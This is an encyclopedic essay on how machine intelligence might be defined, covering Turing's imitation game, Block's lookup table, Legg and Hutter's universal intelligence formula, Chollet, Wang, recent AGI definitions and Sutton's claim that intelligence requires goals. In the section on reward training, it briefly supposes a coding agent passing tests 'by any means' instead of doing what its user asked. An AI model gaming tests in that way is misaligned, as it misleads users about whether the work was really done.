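# Defining intelligence in artificial systems: sentience, causal understanding, purpose and teleology as criteria

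## What a definition of machine intelligence has to settle

A definition of machine intelligence sets out what a machine must do, or what must be true of it, to count as intelligent. Researchers have never agreed on one. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions of intelligence. Some, called performance definitions, consider only what a system achieves. Others also require a property such as having goals, understanding causes or being able to feel. A criterion is any property that people use to decide whether something is intelligent. Two people who use different criteria can agree on every fact about a machine's behaviour and construction and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

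### Turing's substitute question

Much of the argument goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Turing began by asking whether machines can think, and saw that the natural first step was to define "machine" and "think". But if those definitions followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced it with a question about an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later writers call this the Turing Test, though they usually mean a simpler version in which a judge questions a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the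 judge cannot tell them apart.

Turing dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion", though he admitted that not everyone would accept his imitation game as a substitute. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no better than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questions.

If a machine does well in Turing's game, a definition has to settle whether its conversation constitutes intelligence or is only evidence of intelligence, which could mislead. Turing's paper gives some support to both views. Replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the game suggests that there is nothing more to ask once a machine does well. But Turing also compares the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion",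 and these teachers treat the answers as evidence of understanding.

William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, treats the game instead as an account of how people come to judge that something is intelligent. On this reading, the verdict depends on the judge as well as the machine. An ordinary user in a friendly chat may accept a language model (a neural network that has learned to predict text) as intelligent, while an expert who probes for weaknesses rejects it. Rapaport thinks that whether people take the machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. That may well be right about the social effects, but someone who wants to know whether the user or the expert judged correctly still needs a definition.

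### Kinds of definition and how to judge them

People use definitions for different purposes, and they often misunderstand each other because they don't say which one they have in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition descriptive if it spells out what a word already means. Such a definition is open to objection if it doesn't fit how people use the word. It is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate, a stricter standard, if it has no possible ones.

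A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a term and need not match earlier use. If someone stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, nobody can object that raimexes are not really rational. A laboratory could similarly stipulate that a program is "intelligent" if it scores above 90 on some test. That definition could not be wrong, but it would not tell people whether the program is intelligent in the sense they care about.

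Explication lies between the two. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that suits a particular purpose. An explication keeps the central uses of the old concept and stipulates the rest. Peter Strawson objected that this merely changes the subject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts, Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from loose wording, so replacing an old problem with a clearer one is a gain. Turing's critics could raise Strawson's objection, and his defenders could give Carnap's answer.

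Carnap judged an explication by four standards, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state general laws or connect it to theories they already trust. Finally, it should be as simple as the other standards allow.

Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, took over Carnap's list and worked out what it means for artificial intelligence:

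- Closeness to common usage means that the definition must cover a normal human being, must not shut out animals and machines by requiring some human peculiarity, and must not be so broad that an ordinary sorting program qualifies.
- A sharp boundary rules out defining intelligence through "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless one defines those words first.
- A fruitful definition gives researchers guidance on which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out.
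- Simplicity matters because people find a simpler concept easier to use.

These standards can conflict. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining intelligence as the time taken to run 100 metres. The definition is exact and simple, but it has lost all similarity to what anyone means by the word. Nobody would accept so great a loss, but people do accept smaller ones. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them. Wang concludes that choosing a definition means weighing the standards against each other, and that researchers set the weights subjectively. Two careful people could therefore apply the same four standards and reach different definitions.

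### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

A definition also has to settle whether each criterion is necessary for intelligence, sufficient for it, or only evidence of it. The claim that a criterion is necessary fails if a single intelligent thing lacks it, and the claim that it is sufficient fails if a single unintelligent thing has it. If the criterion is only evidence, finding it makes intelligence more likely, and no single counterexample refutes that, though a great many would show that it is poor evidence. Mitchell Porter (1997), in the mailing-list discussion *Humongous Lookup Table*, explained evidence with a thermometer. Rising mercury is a good reason to think that a liquid is hot, but being hot is not the same as making mercury rise, and other things can make it rise too.

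Turing claimed only that success in the imitation game is sufficient. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it loses. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does succeed. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, gives tests a weaker role, in which each provides evidence about a system's intelligence but none settles the matter.

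### Four test cases

Four systems are useful for trying out any proposed criterion.

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. It reliably produces an outcome that a person chose, using a very simple mechanism. Hardly anyone would call it intelligent, so a criterion that a thermostat meets is probably not sufficient for intelligence.

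A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs interrupted by random tumbles. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it drifts towards the food. Nobody designed it or set its target, and unlike a thermostat, it can starve.

The giant lookup table, which exists only in a thought experiment, converses as well as a person just by finding replies that someone stored in advance.

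A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out long tasks. Developers usually train the model further by rewarding good results. The agent does a far wider range of things than the other three systems, and it is the one people disagree about in practice.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used the lookup table to argue that no amount of good behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that makes one person smarter than another. Turing had earlier mentioned a similar device, a machine that holds a recording of someone reading a sonnet and plays it at suitable moments. He thought that a machine that gave satisfactory, sustained answers to an examiner would be more than such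 an "easy contrivance". Block's lookup table is in effect a recording that covers every possible question.

Block begins by putting the opposing view in its strongest form. Human judges are a weak point in the Turing Test because they may reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or be fooled by a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that played a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning remarks into questions, fooled people in short conversations. Block's version of the view therefore removes the judge and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Under this definition, people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid still count as intelligent, because they have the capacity but are not using it. Block also grants, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" can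 be defined without circularity.

The number of strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. In Block's thought experiment, a team of programmers goes through these strings and keeps those that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might imagine a particular person giving them, and Block suggests an Aunt Bertha. A machine stores the strings they keep. When an interrogator types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, and the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

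Block's argument has two premises. The first is that this machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the interrogator might type. The second is that the machine is not intelligent at all and has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster". If both are true, the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about, a claim Block calls psychologism.

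Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius but is only passing on the grandmasters' skill. Likewise, if the machine types a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun. But if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, Block says, its intelligence would be its own, as a child's is, however much the parents contributed. Block also says that a table that came into existence by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing is of the most elementary sort, so the case does not finally rest on borrowed cleverness. The table lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, though Block admits to being unable to say much about what that richness is. The argument rules out only one way of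 producing behaviour, so Martians whose psychology works quite differently from ours could still be intelligent.

An obvious objection is that no such table could exist. Block estimates its size using some admittedly arbitrary figures. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a tree with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Only the interrogator's fifty sentences then multiply the number of branches, but the same figures still give 10⁷⁵⁰ of them.

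Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so he holds it to intensional adequacy, meaning that it must fit possible cases as well as actual ones. One possible counterexample therefore defeats it, even if nobody could build the machine. Daniel Dennett suggested defining intelligence instead as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block points out that this definition is no longer purely behavioural, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. Anyone who wants a purely behavioural definition will find that objection hard to answer.

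Other critics question how Block describes the case. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues for ground rules, among them that the table must be exhaustive and that no sentient beings may have created it by acting out the responses. The second rule matters because Block's programmers think a great deal while filling the table, which makes it harder to say that no intelligence lies behind its replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, counts against it.

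Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, defends the Turing test against critics who say that passing it can never logically prove intelligence, because intelligence requires some condition beyond behaviour. He replies that the test can still provide evidence, short of logical proof, that the condition holds. Block's lookup table is too large for anyone to build, so any actual machine that converses sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. A language model with a trillion parameters stores something like 10¹³ bits, far too few for 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Block's point about definitions still holds, but this physical limit greatly weakens it as an objection to using conversation as evidence of intelligence. The objection keeps some force because Block also imagines a machine that combines stored trees with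 ELIZA-like tricks, which might do no worse than a bored or distracted person.

If Block is right, something besides behaviour matters, but the argument does not establish what it is. Five properties recur among the proposals. The first is having goals, in the sense that a system's tendency towards some outcome explains what it does. The second is having purposes of its own, not given by a designer or user. The third is causal understanding, the ability to represent what depends on what and so work out what would happen if someone changed something from outside. The fourth is perspicacity, which is seeing what matters in a problem and why an answer is right, as well as producing the answer. The fifth is sentience, the capacity to have experiences, or in the narrow sense, experiences that feel good or bad.

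## Intelligence as performance across many tasks

Many researchers leave all five properties out of their definitions. They hold that a machine is intelligent to the extent that it does well at many different tasks, and that goals, understanding or feelings matter only if they affect its performance. The Turing Test is a narrow version of this idea because it covers only conversation. It also requires a machine to hide some of its strengths, since multiplying large numbers instantly would reveal that it isn't human. Later definitions don't require a machine to imitate a human speaker, and they cover a wider range of tasks.

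### A formula for intelligence

The most exact of these definitions comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condenses what existing expert definitions had in common into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had similarly called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

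To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter let an agent and an environment exchange signals in turn. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. The agent's score is

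Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, which the formula represents only by its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
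- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity because no short program can.
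- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person says 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers continues with 58. An agent that generally favors the simpler pattern does well in simple environments, so the measure gives those environments more weight. The weight depends on how complex an environment is, rather than how difficult it is. For example, an intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

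To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with K equal to 2, 4 and 8. A generalist earns 0.5 out of a possible 1.0 in each. A specialist earns 0.2 in the two simpler environments and 1.0 in the most complex.

| K | Weight | Generalist's reward | Weighted | Specialist's reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2500 | 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.2 | 0.0500 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.0313 | 0.2 | 0.0125 |
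| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.5 | 0.0020 | 1.0 | 0.0039 |
| Total | | | 0.158 | | 0.066 |

A plain average would put the two agents nearly level, at 0.50 and 0.47. With the weights, the generalist scores more than twice as much, because the specialist's perfect result adds only 0.004. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and did nothing else, below a crude program that records which actions have led to rewards after which observations. That program can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

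A specialist can still outscore a generalist. An agent that earned 1.0 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two would score 0.25, more than the generalist. The full sum contains far more than three environments, so an agent can't normally score well by succeeding in only one, but simple environments still count for more. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

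Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K in general. Legg and Hutter accept this, since a definition need not also be a practical test. No real computer could run the agent with the highest possible score either, which Hutter had earlier described and called AIXI. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by the same 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, replaces the infinite sum with a random sample of short programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the formula as a formal definition of machine intelligence and names its incomputability as the main difficulty.

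### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K does too. The language here is set by the reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine can matter a great deal in this formula because the length is an exponent. A translator only 20 bits long, which converts programs for one machine into programs for another, could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. For many other purposes the choice hardly matters, because the translator's length is fixed.

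Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. Their example starts with AIXI, built with an ordinary reference machine, and an environment that responds to its first action. If the agent takes the same first action as AIXI, the environment gives no reward from then on; after any other first action, it always gives full reward. This environment is computable, so it belongs in the sum, and a different reference machine can give it 99.9 per cent of the weight. Scored with that machine, the supposedly perfect AIXI gets at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action gets at least 0.999. By a related construction, some choice of machine brings any computable policy, including one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the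 score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter anticipated this problem. They suggested allowing only very simple reference machines and expected that switching between them would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness found some support for this, since small changes to their own machine had little effect on the results, but they acknowledge trying only one basic design. Attempts to identify a natural machine have been less successful. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable pattern in how easily machines simulate one another and proved that none exists. Requiring the machine to have a short translator to some standard machine still leaves the choice of standard machine open.

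*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) makes a more modest proposal. It allows negative rewards and requires the reference machine to give every environment the same complexity as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly zero, which seems right. The requirement excludes some odd machines but still allows a great many. The paper also suggests that the measure's dependence on the reference machine "could be considered a feature", since someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could pick a machine on which chess environments have short programs. That is true, but it turns a universal measure into a family of measures, one for each view of which tasks matter.

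*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that predictors with different reference machines converge as they see more data, but it denies that this yields a universal starting point. Convergence is less help to agents that act, because an agent that expects disaster if it ever leaves its routine never gathers the data that would correct it, as Leike and Hutter point out. Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the need to choose, since one must then decide how much each machine counts; *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that this leaves the same range of starting assumptions as before. The formula can still rank agents once people agree on a machine, but it gives no basis for choosing one.

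### Skill and where it came from

The formula leaves out how an agent acquired its abilities. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system started with, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

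Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, to go with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76 per cent on the original version with a limited computing budget, and about 88 per cent with a far larger one. The organisers have since published harder versions. Even a perfect score would not establish how intelligent a system is by Chollet's definition, which also depends on how much practice the system had on similar puzzles.

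Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which means that the system has limited computing power, must respond in real time, and cannot restrict in advance what tasks may turn up. Adaptation means using past experience to prepare for the future, and an attempt still counts if the future turns out differently. Wang includes only changes within a system's own lifetime, so the evolution that gave a bacterium its way of finding food does not count as intelligence. He considers the opposite of intelligence to be "having a constant and invariant ability", rather than failure. A thermostat has such an ability, and so does a sorting program that never makes a mistake. A language-model agent is harder to classify because it adapts to what it reads during a task, but this does not change its internal settings if its developers keep them fixed after training.

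Wang also objects that AIXI amounts to considering every possibility and picking the best, which people do not usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem. Legg and Hutter think that resource limits should not be part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Both examples are persuasive, and they don't quite conflict. The rat example suggests that using fewer resources adds nothing to intelligence when ability is equal, while Wang's suggests that some methods would not count as intelligent however well they worked.

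In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve new goals using computational algorithms, and they define human intelligence in almost the same way. On this definition, a good intelligence test uses kinds of questions that the person has never practised, because success at familiar tasks shows achievement or expertise instead. Gignac and Szodorai judged in early 2024 that AI systems had shown plenty of achievement and some expertise, but much less intelligence. That judgement can change as systems succeed at tasks that their training did not cover.

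These definitions give different answers about the lookup table. Block's machine would score poorly under Legg and Hutter's formula because it can only converse, just as Deep Blue can only play chess. But Leike and Hutter prove that a bigger table can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if it lists AIXI's moves for a long enough initial period and later rewards count for little. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent, since they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Anyone who shares Block's intuition will see this as a refutation of the formula.

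The other three definitions exclude the table. It acquires no new skills, so it has no efficiency in Chollet's sense. Its ability is constant, which Wang considers the opposite of intelligence. And no remark is novel to it, because someone prepared an answer to every possible remark in advance. But these reasons all concern the table's history or inner workings, so the three definitions are not purely about performance. Two systems that behave identically from now on could differ in intelligence because of their pasts.

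Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, want a black-box definition, one that testers can apply by watching only inputs and outputs. They treat intelligence as a combination of learning, knowledge and reasoning that comes in degrees. It does not require autonomy, agency or sentience. By sentience they mean having a model of the world that includes oneself, rather than the capacity for experience. A simple control system has agency but is not intelligent. The definition is also meant to exclude a table that holds the best move for every situation, which has perfect skill without intelligence.

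That seems right for a table that plays a small game, because a tester could change the rules and watch it fail. It doesn't work for Block's machine, which chooses each reply based on the whole conversation so far. A user who taught it a new word game would see it pick up the rules, and for an hour it would give every outward sign of learning. A definition based only on inputs and outputs has to count that machine as intelligent, and Legg and Hutter accept this result for their own definition.

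### Measuring machines against people

A less abstract approach takes the human range of abilities as the standard. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their measure on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing how people's results on many tests vary together. They take ten abilities from the theory and give each a tenth of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its successor GPT-5 a little under 60. GPT-5 did well on knowledge and mathematics but got almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights raise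 the same question as the reference machine, since somebody had to decide that hearing counts for as much as reasoning.

Four months later, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nature* that general intelligence has already arrived. They use a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and require both breadth across fields and depth within them. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they set aside the common demands that such a system be perfect, master every field, work as a human brain does, and surpass humans. No individual person meets the first two demands or the last, so it would be unfair to impose them on a machine.

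Chen and colleagues then assess the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. Johnson notes that in one Turing test, judges mistook the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The next tier is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than people require of one another as evidence of intelligence.

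Much of their article answers objections, and the philosophy site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes several of the answers:

- Language models state falsehoods with confidence. So do people, who have false memories and biases.
- They have no bodies. But people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence.
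- They do not set their own goals. Neither would an oracle that answered only when asked, and it could still be intelligent.
- They need vastly more data than a child does. But a chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a single year.

The answer about data puts them in direct conflict with Chollet, who considers the quicker learner the more intelligent of the two chess masters. Critics also attacked this answer, among others, in the discussion on Daily Nous. Elisa Freschi replied that the gap between a child and a language model is too large for this comparison, and that the easiest explanation is that the child recognises patterns while the model relies on sheer quantity. Daniel Story argued that if general intelligence means doing nearly everything humans can do, and some of those things involve moving a body, then requiring a body follows from the authors'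 definition and is not a prejudice. The alien on the radio might be intelligent without being generally intelligent in their sense. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises them for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, used Block's lookup table to argue against the definition that Chen and colleagues start from. He added that when people infer intelligence from behaviour, they look for the best explanation of that behaviour and should use everything they know. If a human gives a good answer without help, the best explanation is the kind of thinking that other humans do. If a program gives the same answer, its makers and its training are relevant too. This is a fair account of how evidence works, and it shows why the same behaviour can support different conclusions. But Maudlin also said that language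 models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Part of the disagreement between Chen and colleagues and Hendrycks's group is about memory. David Duffy, another contributor to Daily Nous, compared a model that cannot recall earlier conversations to a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and did not think this deficit rules out general intelligence. If he is right, a system could score close to zero on one of Hendrycks's ten abilities and still be generally intelligent. Its scores across the ten would then be better read as a profile of strengths and gaps than as a measure of how far it is from general intelligence.

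### Who decides what counts as success

All these definitions need a standard of success. For Hendrycks's group it is the educated adult, and for Block's conversational machine it was a reply that people would find sensible. Gignac and Szodorai note that programmers set an AI system's goals, so a chess program's "goal" of winning does not come from its own desire. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the standard is the reward. They admit that "reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment", and that rewards for particular agents are not a feature of the universe itself. They build the reward into the environment for convenience, and observe that if the agent controlled it, the perfect agent would award itself the maximum forever.

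An agent's score depends heavily on which outcomes are rewarded. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that seeks the lowest possible reward, and show that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. The twin plans as well as AIXI does, but the formula ranks AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible and the twin as the least, when the only difference is which outcomes someone labelled as good. The same problem comes up with living things, which have no designer to label outcomes. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

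## Whether an intelligent system must have goals

Some researchers think that a system is intelligent only if it has goals of its own, and that meeting an observer's standard is not enough. An observer can score a bacterium by how many offspring it produces, for example, without assuming that the bacterium has any goals.

McCarthy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and both sides can start from this definition. The word "computational" excludes whatever depends on strength, money or luck. Being tall helps a person reach a high shelf, for example, but the computational part is working out that a chair would help. McCarthy thought that intelligence comes in kinds and degrees, and he was willing to call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performed impressively using only mechanisms that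 researchers already understood. He admitted that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. His definition also does not specify whose goals a system has to achieve, or whether it must have any goals when nobody is asking it to do something.

### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton thinks that it must. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence", and that language models do not have one. His argument runs as follows:

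- A system must have goals to be intelligent. Without them it is "just a behaving system".
- Only a goal makes one action better or worse than another. A system without a goal has no right thing to say, so it cannot learn from experience what the right thing is.
- Predicting the next word of a text is not a goal, because it does not change the world. The words arrive whatever the system predicts.
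- A model that only predicts text therefore has no goal, and is not intelligent.

Sutton bases the requirement of having goals on McCarthy's definition, but McCarthy mentions only the ability to achieve them. A system that did nothing until someone gave it a goal, but could then pursue almost any goal, would have the ability McCarthy describes without having a goal of its own. Sutton needs a further reason to call such a system unintelligent, and he doesn't give one in the interview. If a thermostat has a goal, then having a goal is not sufficient for intelligence either. Sutton held in 2016 that whether it has one depends on the observer, according to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*.

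The claim about better and worse is true of actions but not of predictions. A forecast of rain is right if it rains, whatever the forecaster wants. In its first stage of training, a language model guesses the next word of a text, and the actual next word shows how good the guess was. Patel made this point, but Sutton replied that a word in a conversation is something the model does, and that the training text shows only what a person did in that situation, not whether it was a good thing to do. Sutton's reply is fair, because a model can learn from text alone how an argument between neighbours usually continues and still have no standard for judging which remark would be worth making.

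Sutton also said that language models are never surprised, because an unexpected answer from a user does not lead them to change. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem often notices that its approach is wrong and starts again. Sutton doesn't count this because he wants the change to last. But lasting change is a requirement for learning. A chess program whose settings never change still plays to win, so a failure to learn does not show that a system has no goal.

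Requiring a goal to involve changing the world also seems too strict. An astronomer can have the goal of predicting an eclipse without any hope of influencing it. It is the astronomer's goal because the astronomer takes steps to reach it, such as repeating an observation that looks wrong. A network in its first stage of training takes no such steps. It doesn't choose what to read or look for better evidence, and a separate procedure alters its settings after each mistake. Patel answered that next-word prediction is the model's goal, but it is probably more accurate to call it its trainers' goal. Sutton may well be right, then, that a pure text predictor has no goals, although his reason is weak. Whether it also lacks intelligence depends on whether having an ability requires having a goal, a claim he does not defend.

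### Training by reward

The language models that most people use are first trained to predict text. Developers then give them problems, score their attempts, and adjust them so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. The scores supply the difference between better and worse that Sutton found missing. Patel pointed out that a model trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right.

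Sutton largely conceded this. In mathematics, he said, the models "can have a goal to find the proof", and people have in some way given them that goal. He called mathematics a special case because its consequences follow from known rules, as in planning, whereas an agent has to learn from experience what its actions will do in the physical world. That difference affects how many goals a model can pursue successfully but not whether it has any, so Sutton's argument no longer covers language models in general.

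About a week later, Patel replied more fully in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one word, and he thinks the two methods work best together. A model that began by writing at random would almost never produce a correct proof, so its trainers would have nothing to reward. Imitating people first allows some attempts to succeed, and rewards then turn the model into what Patel calls "a coherent agent with goals and self-awareness". As evidence, he cites such models' ability to solve olympiad problems and write whole working applications, where success does not depend on sounding like a person. Among other points, he grants Sutton that people build the exercises on which the models train, and that a single score at the end of a long attempt carries very little information.

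Sutton's description fits a language-model agent even less well. An agent asked to repair a faulty program may work on its own for hours, reading the code, making a change, running the tests, and trying something else if they fail. It alters files on a real computer, and it can tell from the test results which changes helped. This activity meets both of the conditions that Sutton said text prediction fails. The agent might still pursue something other than what its user asked for, such as passing the tests by any means, but that would also be a goal.

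In 2026 Sutton emphasized learning more. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he still called having a goal a central part of intelligence, but his main complaint about language models was that their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use them. He also called the models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and put the fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". The firm's summary applies that figure to language models. The figure is a rough guess, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier verdict. If skill with language can give a system a quarter of intelligence, then a goal is one component of intelligence among several rather than its essence.

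### Whose goals count

Sutton does not require an agent to invent its ultimate goal. "The reward function is arbitrary", he told Patel. For a chess player the reward is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts. He would add a reward for understanding the environment better. The agent must find the steps toward its goal for itself. In temporal-difference learning, which Sutton invented, the agent keeps an estimate of its chance of eventual success. When a chess program captures a piece, the estimate rises, and the rise immediately reinforces the move, long before the game is won. He thinks people who spend ten years building a company keep going in much the same way.

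Sutton went further in a lecture at MIT, saying that an intelligent agent has to be able to tell that it is doing well and has to set problems for itself, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, trying to find out what each one could do. Nobody could build all of those small problems into the baby beforehand. Even so, in Sutton's proposed design, the agent sets its own problems in pursuit of a reward it did not choose.

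If goals can come from outside, an intelligent servant is conceivable. A good butler may spend the day carrying out an employer's wishes and show great intelligence in doing so. Joanna Bryson (2010) similarly writes that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence. Bryson is discussing who is responsible for what robots do, but she assumes that a robot can be intelligent while people settle its goals. The comparison with a butler is limited because a human servant also wants wages and time off. The butler example shows that a goal can come from someone else and still guide intelligent action, but not that a system unable to take up any goal could be intelligent.

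According to City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* (2026), the philosopher Bai Tongdong holds that human intelligence includes working out which tasks are worth pursuing, as well as succeeding at tasks that others have set. The DeepMind program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go without ever judging the game worth playing, since people had given it that aim. Bai draws on the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who gave compassion a central place, and imagines a "Mencian test" in which a machine must recognise suffering and respond well to it. He leaves open whether a perfect response would demonstrate moral intelligence or only a convincing simulation. Block's lookup table raises the same doubt about conversation.

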